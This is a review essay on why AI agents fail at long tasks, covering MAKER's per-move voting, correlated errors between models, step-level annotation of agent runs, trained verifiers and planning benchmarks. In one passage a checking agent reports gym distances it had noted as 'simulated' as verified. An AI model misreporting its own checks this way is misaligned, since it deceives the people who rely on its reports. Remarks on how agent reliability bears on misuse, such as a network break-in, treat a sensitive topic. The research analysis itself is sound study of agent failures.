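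Independent slips explain only part of this. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18% of the time with random word choice switched on, but never with it off. At the 18% rate, ten attempts would produce at least one solution about 87% of the time. With nine disks, it failed under both settings. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, although a constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. Claude also went wrong after about four moves of the River Crossing puzzle, so the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty.

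Newer models get much further, at least when they handle one move at a time. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row must swap sides, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In Apple's tests, models collapsed at about four checkers a side, or 24 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 the strategy and called the model separately for each move. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 14 checkers a side, or 224 moves, in 36% of runs.

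### How MAKER works

MAKER, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, also makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and MAKER passes both to the next call.

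No call includes the earlier answers, so the model cannot continue a pattern of its own mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues tested a sample of moves and found that the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests that much of the collapse in Apple's experiment came from having the model write the whole solution in one answer.

MAKER then chooses each move by vote. It collects answers to the same prompt until one has *k* more votes than any other, counting two answers as the same only if both the move and the position match. Because the vote is on proposed moves, this method could also work where a move cannot be undone, whereas restarting could not.

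The last part of MAKER is a filter that discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and then asks the model again. The model was wrong in about 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long answer, it misread the pegs early on and then repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

### Why a small lead is enough

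Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and, as the worst case, all wrong answers agree with each other. The vote ends when either side leads by *k*. If the right answer wins after *a* wrong votes, it has *a* + *k* votes of its own, and that particular sequence of votes has probability *p*^(*a* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*a*. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)^(*a* + *k*) × *p*^*a*. The first is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *a* is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the chance that the right answer wins is

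*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If *p* is close to 1, the chance of a wrong winner is about ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*. Over *s* steps, the chance of at least one wrong winner is at most about *s* times as large. To keep it below a small number δ, the system needs

*k* ≈ ln(*s* / δ) / ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The required lead *k* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, raising *k* by one makes a wrong answer 99 times less likely to win the vote, so the system can handle 99 times as many steps at the same risk. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, assuming independent errors.

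| Error rate per answer | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, whose error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, and calculated that *k* = 3 would be enough. At that error rate, the puzzle takes about three votes per move, or 3.15 million in total, plus the discarded answers. GPT-4.1 nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made fewer errors, but by their estimates either would have cost thousands of dollars more.

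Voting becomes expensive if each call covers many moves, because a vote is correct only if every move in it is right. At 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of 500-move answers would be entirely correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the puzzle would then cost about 150 times as much for the same *k*.

MAKER made every move correctly. Three votes settled most moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round.

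### What people supplied

Voting removed the slips, but the models did not have to produce a plan because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, although they note that it is the one models most often suggest themselves. They also defined each step as one move and gave each call an exact and complete description of the puzzle. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan, and names planning and generating ideas as the next step.

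Few long projects offer all of this. Someone breaking into a company's network, for example, does not have a complete list of its machines and defences, and cannot know in advance how many steps the job will take. MAKER shows that slips alone give little protection once somebody has divided a task into small steps with a known state, but it provides much less evidence about tasks where that division is the hard part.

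Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in small steps, because an agent that handles only one step has little influence and is easier to audit. But such an agent could also fail to notice that the whole project is harmful.

### Steps where the errors repeat

The calculation assumes that a wrong answer does not make the next answer to the same prompt more likely to be wrong. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It got none of the moves wrong both times.

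That is good evidence that most errors do not recur, but the sample could easily have missed a few steps where the model nearly always fails. If there were ten such steps among the million, a sample of 10,000 would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Just one of them would be enough to ruin the run.

Some errors in the full run were correlated. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. Both were wrong far more often than that when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the excess.

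The worst case was step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In both competing wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, and extra samples taken afterwards increased its lead.

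At a step where only 40% of the model's answers are right, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time at *k* = 3 and less than 2% of the time at *k* = 10.

Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, where the models were almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. With 11 checkers a side, voting with *k* = 3 raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 13 a side, it failed every run with or without voting. GPT-5.2 with voting completed the 288-move puzzle with 16 a side in 96% of runs, but never completed the 255-move puzzle with 15 a side. Independent slips cannot explain why the longer puzzle was easier.

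At the hardest steps Pushkin and Abbé examined, o4-mini usually dropped a checker from a long row of identical letters, and GPT-5.2 usually added one. This resembles the models' trouble counting identical items in Dai and Fan's test. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that giving each checker its own number, as the disks have, would prevent many of these errors, though they did not test this. If they are right, whether a failure recurs can depend on how people write down the problem. Having the model write out several future moves before choosing one also rescued many runs.

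The hard steps differed greatly between models. Adding votes from a second model might therefore correct the first model's errors, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this combination.

### When different voters make the same mistake

Engineers had a similar hope for ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate people write *N* programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

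Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared classroom cannot explain the overlap. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

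About half of all the faults involved more than one program. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has returned now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

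Language models share many errors too. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the overlap was larger between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. On the law questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A tempting wrong option could cause this even if the models had little else in common. Tieman and Markou found a link between similar writing and shared errors. They adjusted for how often other models' wrong answers to each question matched, so tempting options are unlikely to explain the link.

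The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for correlated voters given earlier, three voters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

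The overlap is smaller in calculation. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems. The correlation between two models' results was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations with the other models were mostly between 0.38 and 0.54. Some of this correlation must come from problems that were hard for every model.

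Models' errors may overlap less when they carry out a known procedure, as the Checkers Jumping results suggest. If so, a vote among different models would work best against execution errors. It would help less against a false belief or a tempting but wrong approach, which several models may have learned from similar data.

### Voting without a given split

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the model divide the task itself. GPT-4.1 mini proposes several ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems, each with a rule for combining the results. Further calls to the model vote on the proposals. The system repeats this for each part until no part needs splitting or it reaches a depth limit, then votes on the answers and on how to combine them. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of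 the time.

This goes beyond the Towers of Hanoi, because nobody specified how to split up the task. But multiplication has well-known ways to break it into smaller problems and a single right answer. Two good plans for a software project will rarely match word for word, so a model would have to judge which proposals amount to the same plan, and it could make the same mistake in every vote.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a general principle that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can reduce errors almost to zero. However, its theory assumes that the checks never approve a wrong answer. A vote among copies of a model cannot guarantee that, though a program that tests each move against the puzzle's rules can at least guarantee that the move is legal.

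## Step-by-step annotation of thousands of agent runs

In the running-sum test and the Towers of Hanoi, every step has one right answer that a program can check. Most real work has no such answer, so somebody has to read the run and judge each step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,518 runs that people labelled this way, some of which were released as a test called TRAVERSE. Of these runs, 565 are attempts to fix real software problems, 1,851 are computer-use tasks in a command-line terminal, and 102 are analyses of biological data. The software and computer-use runs average about 30 steps, and the biology runs about 10. The software and computer-use runs come from 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so current agents may do better.

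### What counts as a mistake

A step counts as a mistake if it is a decision that changes something (reading a file does not), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads the task away from any path that could still solve it. The third condition cannot be literally true of every labelled mistake, because agents went on to solve 343 tasks after making one.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues took the labels for all the other steps from earlier datasets, then checked and standardised them. The science runs have labels only for the first mistake.

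The published figures imply this breakdown of the runs:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a mistake | 343 | 783 |
| No single mistake found | 804 | 588 |

Agents therefore recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. About 43% of the failed runs had no identifiable turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions, and exclude them from most of their analysis.

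### Mistakes come in clusters

The order of the labels shows how strongly mistakes depend on each other.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

After a wrong step, the next one was about 14 times more likely to be wrong in software and 11 times more likely in computer use. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the three rows would be the same. There would also be fewer runs without mistakes, about 27% of 30-step software runs and 3% of 31-step computer-use runs at these overall rates. The actual shares were 54% and 55%, and differences in run length explain only part of the gap.

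Mistakes may cluster because each one causes the next, as in the running-sum test, or because some tasks are hard for the agent throughout, so that it would make many mistakes even if none affected the others. Differences between runs clearly matter. If every computer-use run had a 5.3% chance of a first mistake at each step, only about 18% of 31-step runs would have no mistakes, compared with the actual 55%. But these differences probably don't explain all of the clustering. Judging by average run lengths, about 22% of steps were wrong in computer-use runs that contained any mistake, and about 10% in such software runs. Both figures are far below the rates straight after a wrong step.

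The labelling may also have created some of the clusters. Many of the step labels come from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators started from the failing test and traced the error back step by step. When they could not decide about a step, they marked it wrong. Annotators who look for chains of errors are likely to find them, so the 14-fold and 11-fold increases may be too large, although it would be surprising if there were no real effect.

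About 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failure. Someone who checks only the end of a failed run will therefore usually see nothing wrong. The figure is less striking than it first appears, because most steps are correct, and even randomly scattered mistakes would leave a correct last step in about 96% of software runs and 89% of computer-use runs. It also includes runs with no labelled mistake, which end on a correct step automatically. Among failed runs with at least one mistake, roughly 70% ended on a correct step.

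### From a wrong belief to a rejected command

A root fault is a new error, and a cascading fault is a consequence of an earlier one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,794 terminal runs, describes a Gemini agent that had to create a shared folder in a system directory. The terminal reported that sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, although the message meant only that the program was not installed. It tried several more commands with sudo, which all failed, and then created the folder in the wrong place. The root fault was the false belief about permission, and the failed commands and misplaced folder followed from it.

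To find out how common this pattern is, Rahman and colleagues had a Gemini model sort 6,967 mistakes into ten families and mark each mistake as root or cascading.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that is root |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
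| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% |

Bad actions are the most common mistakes, but most result from earlier ones. Action errors make up 45% of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. If an agent chooses an unworkable approach or has a false belief about its surroundings, it will issue commands that fail for reasons it does not understand, and fixing those commands one at a time will not correct the underlying error. Root faults fall from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

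But the pattern has many exceptions. The action family is so large that it still contains about 1,100 root faults, more than any other family. A quarter of first mistakes are bad actions, and some of these may be ordinary slips.

Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different categories. They found that 58% of the errors that decided a failed run came from misusing information the agent already had, and 33% from a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single type, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Misused information was the leading cause in all 21 combinations of model and agent software tested, so changing the model would not remove this kind of error, though another model might avoid it on the same task. Their study is not an independent confirmation, because about 71% of its runs came from the data released with CodeTracer, which TRAVERSE also uses.

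### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% is low mainly because most runs with mistakes were computer-use runs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project has tests, and a failing test exposes an error even if the agent's reasoning missed it, as it did in 76% of cases. A passing test then confirms the repair. A terminal task often has no such check, so an agent may suspect a problem without being able to tell whether it has fixed it. Noticing a mistake seems to help very little by itself. Within each domain, the recovery rates of agents that noticed their first mistake and agents that did not differed by at most two percentage points.

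Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the runs differ in other ways too. The published figures imply that agents solved about 77% of the software tasks when their run contained no labelled mistake, only slightly more than the 72% they solved after one. In computer use, the rates were about 51% and 19%. Many of the software mistakes may therefore have been less serious. The sample is also unusual. Agents solved about three-quarters of its software tasks, compared with the 33% to 38% that Li and colleagues report for CodeTracer's broader collection. They had also removed successful runs of fewer than ten steps, which are the least likely to contain a mistake, and this would make recovery look more common. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains "directional".

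### Finding the first mistake

A verifier that spotted the first mistake as it happened might stop it from spreading. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each to name the step where the run first went wrong. The best model found the exact step in 27% of the faulty software runs and 32% of the faulty computer-use runs. In the much shorter science runs, the best score was 63%. The models often came close. In the software runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 22% of the time but was within three steps 49% of the time.

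Models score higher when they only have to decide whether a run contains a mistake, but these scores depend heavily on how many of the test runs are faulty. Rahman and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of faulty runs a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The large models' best F1 was 88% for computer use and 70% for software. A program that flagged every run would do almost as well, scoring about 86% and 68%, because 75% of the computer-use runs and 51% of the software runs in TRAVERSE contain a mistake.

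A small model can learn to do better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. First, another model received the correct labels and wrote out reasons for them, and Scout learned to imitate these analyses. Scout then wrote its own analyses, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the labels. For a run with at least one mistake, the reward was

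reward = 0.7 × *C* × *W* + 0.3 × *V*

where *C* is the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct, *W* is the share of wrong steps it labelled wrong, and *V* is 1 if it judged correctly that the run was faulty and 0 if it did not. Multiplying *C* and *W* prevents an easy way to cheat. If the reward used their average, a model could get half marks for labelling every step correct, because *C* would be 1 and *W* would be 0. The product gives it nothing. If Scout finds one of three mistakes and raises no false alarms, its reward is 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3, or about 0.53.

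Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large models on software and computer-use runs it had not seen. Rahman and colleagues report that the skill also carried over to science, which its training did not include. Finding errors therefore depends on more than a model's general ability. Anyone with suitable labelled runs could train a similar verifier, which makes it harder to rely on undetected errors as a lasting protection against harm.

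### Choosing among several runs

Rahman and colleagues also had Scout choose the most promising of several finished runs of each task. The last column of the table shows the share of the original failures that this selection removed.

| Test | Runs per task | Success with one run | Success with Scout's choice | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
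| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (science) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The runs for the first two tests came from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), who had collected them to test their own verifier. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 produced all five runs, so the gain shows how much retries and a good verifier can help a single agent. On SWE-bench, the three runs came from three different models, so the gain also includes the benefit of switching models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 76.8% on its own, only about one percentage point less than the runs Scout selected.

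Scout's reported Terminal-Bench score of 90.2% may be slightly too high. By one count, even a perfect choice among these runs would solve only 80 of the 89 tasks, or 89.9%. The two figures may come from different ways of counting, but Scout's result was evidently close to the limit.

A verifier cannot help with a task if every run has failed. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers a newer set of runs, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in a single run, and a perfect choice among five runs would have solved 92.1%. If every run of every task had had the same independent 83.1% chance of success, all five runs would have failed on about one task in 7,000. They all failed on about seven of the 89 tasks. Retries could therefore remove roughly half of this agent's failures, because the rest were on tasks it failed in all five runs.

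Much of that second half may be specific to one agent. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of all the systems on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, they found that 98.9% of the tasks had been solved at least once. Lucky successes are more likely in a pool that size, but the result also suggests that few tasks are too hard for every system. The weaker models in CodeTracer shared more failures. Li and colleagues divided their tasks into 340 categories and found 65 that none of the five models solved, including formal verification and computer vision.

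Picking out a successful run is also difficult. The verifier built by Kwok and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 86.5%, a little over a third of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. Given one successful and one failed run, it preferred the successful one 74.7% of the time after a single reading and 77.5% after 16 readings. Repeated readings remove the random part of the verifier's error, but the verifier keeps making the same misjudgements on the harder pairs.

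Letting an agent run longer is a poor substitute for a new attempt. In CodeTracer, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38% of its tasks within 40 rounds and 42% within 100, with no gains after that. GPT-5 made no progress after round 40. Li and colleagues found that agents that committed to a wrong idea early often spent the extra rounds on repeated searches and trial and error.

### Ninety-five failed runs by teams of agents

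Earlier researchers had mainly identified the type of failure or the agent responsible. MAST, a 2025 scheme, lists 14 ways teams of agents fail, such as drifting away from the task or checking a result incorrectly. *Who&When*, also from 2025, collects 184 failed team runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Wang and colleagues used runs from both projects for their November 2026 study, in which Claude traced each failure to its origin.

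They found that such labels can cover very different causes. Of the 95 runs, 44 involved incorrect checking, but the original errors in these runs included wrong decisions, invented facts, misread observations and garbled instructions. Annotators can also assign blame wrongly. In 26 of the 58 longer *Who&When* runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a simple text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

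Errors in *Who&When* runs typically began about 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

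These results understate how often agents recover from errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. If a team had noticed an error, corrected it and finished the task, its run would not have been in the data. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that visible signs of error were about equally common in each. Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Recovery is therefore common among agents that succeed, and the weakness of those that fail is in acting on visible signs of error.

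Claude's estimate that a restored checkpoint would have rescued only 35 of the 95 runs may also be too pessimistic. Judging by actual runs on Terminal-Bench, retries could remove about half of GPT-5.5's failures there, although the tasks and agents were different.

### What labels can show after the fact

How often agents recover depends greatly on what counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues counted any problematic step and found that 71% of successful terminal runs had recovered from at least one error. TRAVERSE counts only decisions that seriously misdirect the run, and found one in only 23% of solved computer-use runs, even though the two studies share many runs.

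Annotators can also read the whole run, so an error that looks obvious to them may have been very hard to see in advance. Zhao and colleagues estimated that a failed run typically became unrecoverable one step after its decisive error, but by "unrecoverable" they mean only that the agent did not recover. To test what an observer could have known at the time, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs and asked whether each was already beyond recovery. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 29% of the runs that were, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

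Using models as judges adds uncertainty. Rahman and colleagues had a second model classify the same mistakes. The two models agreed fairly well on the ten broad families (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the 88 detailed categories (0.30), so the team drew conclusions only from the broader groups. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators, but as a partial check they compared Claude's starting points with the human labels in 88 *Who&When* runs. The two were within one step in 59% of the runs. They need not match, since Claude looked for the earliest cause and the human labels mark the decisive step, but the comparison gives only moderate support to Claude's annotations.

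None of these labels proves that a root fault caused the failure, because that requires changing the step and running the agent again. CodeTracer comes closest to such an experiment. Li and colleagues gave agents a second attempt at tasks they had failed, along with a diagnosis of where the first attempt went wrong. With the same budget as before, the diagnosis raised every model's success rate. At least some of the failures therefore came from errors that the agents could avoid once the errors were pointed out to them.

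## Tests that isolate planning

Planning means choosing a step for what it makes possible later. An agent that plans has to predict what its actions will do and change the plan when those predictions turn out to be wrong. The shop agent that exchanged the pet bed before the office chair failed to predict that the first exchange would close the order.

Annotators traced many failures in real runs to planning and reasoning, but unreliable tools, vague instructions and a long history can also spoil a sound plan in such runs. Several tests from 2026 remove or control some of these factors. They also help to distinguish failures caused by the model from failures caused by the procedure around it, which is the software that determines how the model searches, remembers and checks. If the same model succeeds once someone changes only the procedure, the original failure offers little lasting protection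 against harm, because people can overcome it without waiting for a better model.

### A good-looking first move that loses

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in an environment without randomness. In their main tests, the agent answers questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" or "born in" connect people, places and works. The agent starts at one item and chooses which link to follow next. Each link always leads to the same item, the agent can see every link open to it, and the researchers made sure that a route to the answer exists.

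Suppose an agent has to find the city where a film's director was born. It starts at the film and scores each link by how promising it looks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| First link | Score now | Best score one link later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed in | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Premiered in | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Directed by | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The question asks for a city, so the two links that lead straight to cities look best. An agent that takes the highest score at each step goes to the filming location, where no link leads to the director's birthplace. Beam search, which keeps several partial routes at once, has the same problem because it ranks them by their scores so far. If it keeps two routes, it drops "directed by" before checking the next link. An agent that looks one link ahead finds the total of 1.4 and chooses correctly.

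The search would get this question right if it kept three routes, but Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that no fixed number is always enough. A task can contain one more decoy than the number of routes kept, with each decoy scoring higher than the right move. Restarting the search does not help if the scores are the same each time.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Beam search kept eight routes, and simple lookahead simulated two steps. Their method, FLARE, simulates 16 continuations of up to three steps and has a model compare whole continuations. It uses the results to revise its estimate of the first move, takes only that step, then plans again. The table shows results on questions that typically need two to four links. A trap is a first move that scores well but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, even though a sound move was available.

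| Strategy | Fell for a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at each step | 56.3% | 1.6 | 5.2% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 72.4% | 2.0 | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 24.7% | 2.8 | 21.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.4 | 29.6% | 71.8% |

After an early error, agents that relied on step-by-step scores rarely reached the answer, with or without beam search. Agents that used lookahead recovered from some errors, wherever they occurred. All the strategies failed when the researchers forced them to start with a trap, but this is close to true by definition, since a trap is a move that ruins or greatly lengthens the route. It is more informative that the strategies did about equally well when forced to start with a correct move, because this means most of the difference between them comes from a single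 early choice.

This deficit comes mainly from the software's procedure, which made the model score one link at a time. Changing only that procedure raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 46.9% to 58.1% in one of the two agent frameworks tested. In the same framework, GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 58.2% when it picked the best-scoring link at each step.

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. They treat ordinary written reasoning as a way of picking the best-looking next step, but a model can also use its reasoning to think several steps ahead. Their proofs cover only cases where the scores are a poor guide to what comes later, and training can improve the scores. In their second test, a simulated household, an ordinary GPT-4o mini agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and one with FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement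 learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any explicit search, which is less than one task short of the FLARE agent on the 200 tasks they used.

Lookahead also has limits. The agent could simulate each move perfectly in the knowledge graph, but it cannot do so with a customer or an unfamiliar computer. An agent can also miss anything beyond the point where its simulation stops. Wang, Wu and colleagues show that in the worst case, an agent looking *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps misses (*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1) rewards, rounded down. For example, an agent looking two steps ahead in a 13-step task would miss four rewards.

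### Task families that grow longer

Knowledge-graph tasks take only a few moves, so they cannot show what happens to planning as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a collection of task families with progressively longer levels. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an agent that takes 50 actions and fails at an eight-action purchase has still failed a short task. The researchers lengthen tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one.

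GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 trajectories on websites, in computer terminals, with databases and with two simulated robot arms, and 1,995 of them failed. As tasks got longer, success usually held up at first and then dropped abruptly. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, and on 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three levels. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a fall from 93% to 7% would require a task about 34 times as long. The robot's world contained only three cubes, so the longest tasks were probably much shorter than that.

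But in the robot test, the agent had to write the whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not revise anything. In one failed run, the plan had an arm grasp a second cube while it was still holding the first. An agent that could watch the arm might have noticed the mistake. About 95% of the robot failures counted as planning errors, partly because this set-up left the agent little else to get wrong.

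The drop on websites and in terminals may also look somewhat steeper than it is, because the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably lucky.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks grow longer. But their charts break failures down by type of task and by model, not by length, so this shift is hard to assess. Planning errors were the largest group for both models, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Memory limits accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Claude more often missed or misread its surroundings, which accounted for 33% of its failures. Switching from one model to the other might therefore fix memory failures, but it seems less likely to fix bad planning.

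A language model assigned these labels, and the evidence that it did so accurately is weak. Two experts first labelled 40 failed trajectories and agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. The model then agreed more closely with one human annotator, at 0.84, which mostly shows that it can reproduce one person's reading of the categories. The categories also overlap. In one terminal run, an agent saved a list of files to disk, which left the screen blank, and then answered that there were no files. The agent wrongly predicted the effect of a command, and an annotator could reasonably call that a false assumption, a misread environment or a planning error.

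### Tools that fail and routes that close

Revising a plan is easiest to study when the researchers decide what goes wrong. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 tasks in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools. An agent cannot see all the tools at once, so it has to search for them, and each one supplies information that another needs. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

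The researchers can then block some of the routes to the answer, always leaving at least one open. They replace a necessary tool with one that reports an error, one that does a related but different job, or one that silently returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna".

Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% of the tasks correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 52%. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest. Poor recovery explains only part of this drop, because a task with a single long solution is harder than one with several short ones, even for an agent that replans perfectly.

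The trajectories are better evidence. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocking, the agent made some progress, took a step that led nowhere, and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, only 3% of failures came after the agent had got back on track. Both figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out agents that recovered and finished.

In 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. Agents tended to use the tools they had found most recently, but forgetting does not fully explain the failures, because a useful tool often turned up again after the agent had gone off track and the agent still did not choose it.

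Silent failures did the most damage. Agents never passed an explicit error message on as data, but after a silent failure they fed the false value into a later call 42% of the time (56% for GPT-5.4). Better software could prevent some of this. A program that checks each refund status against a list of permitted ones would reject "tuna", but it would accept a wrong status that is on the list.

Whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the researchers were in effect supplying a perfect verifier. This suggests a deficit in the model, or at least in a model working from a history that already contains errors. The researchers did not restart the agents with a clean history, so the experiment cannot distinguish failures that would recur in a fresh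 run from failures that depend on what happened earlier in the same run.

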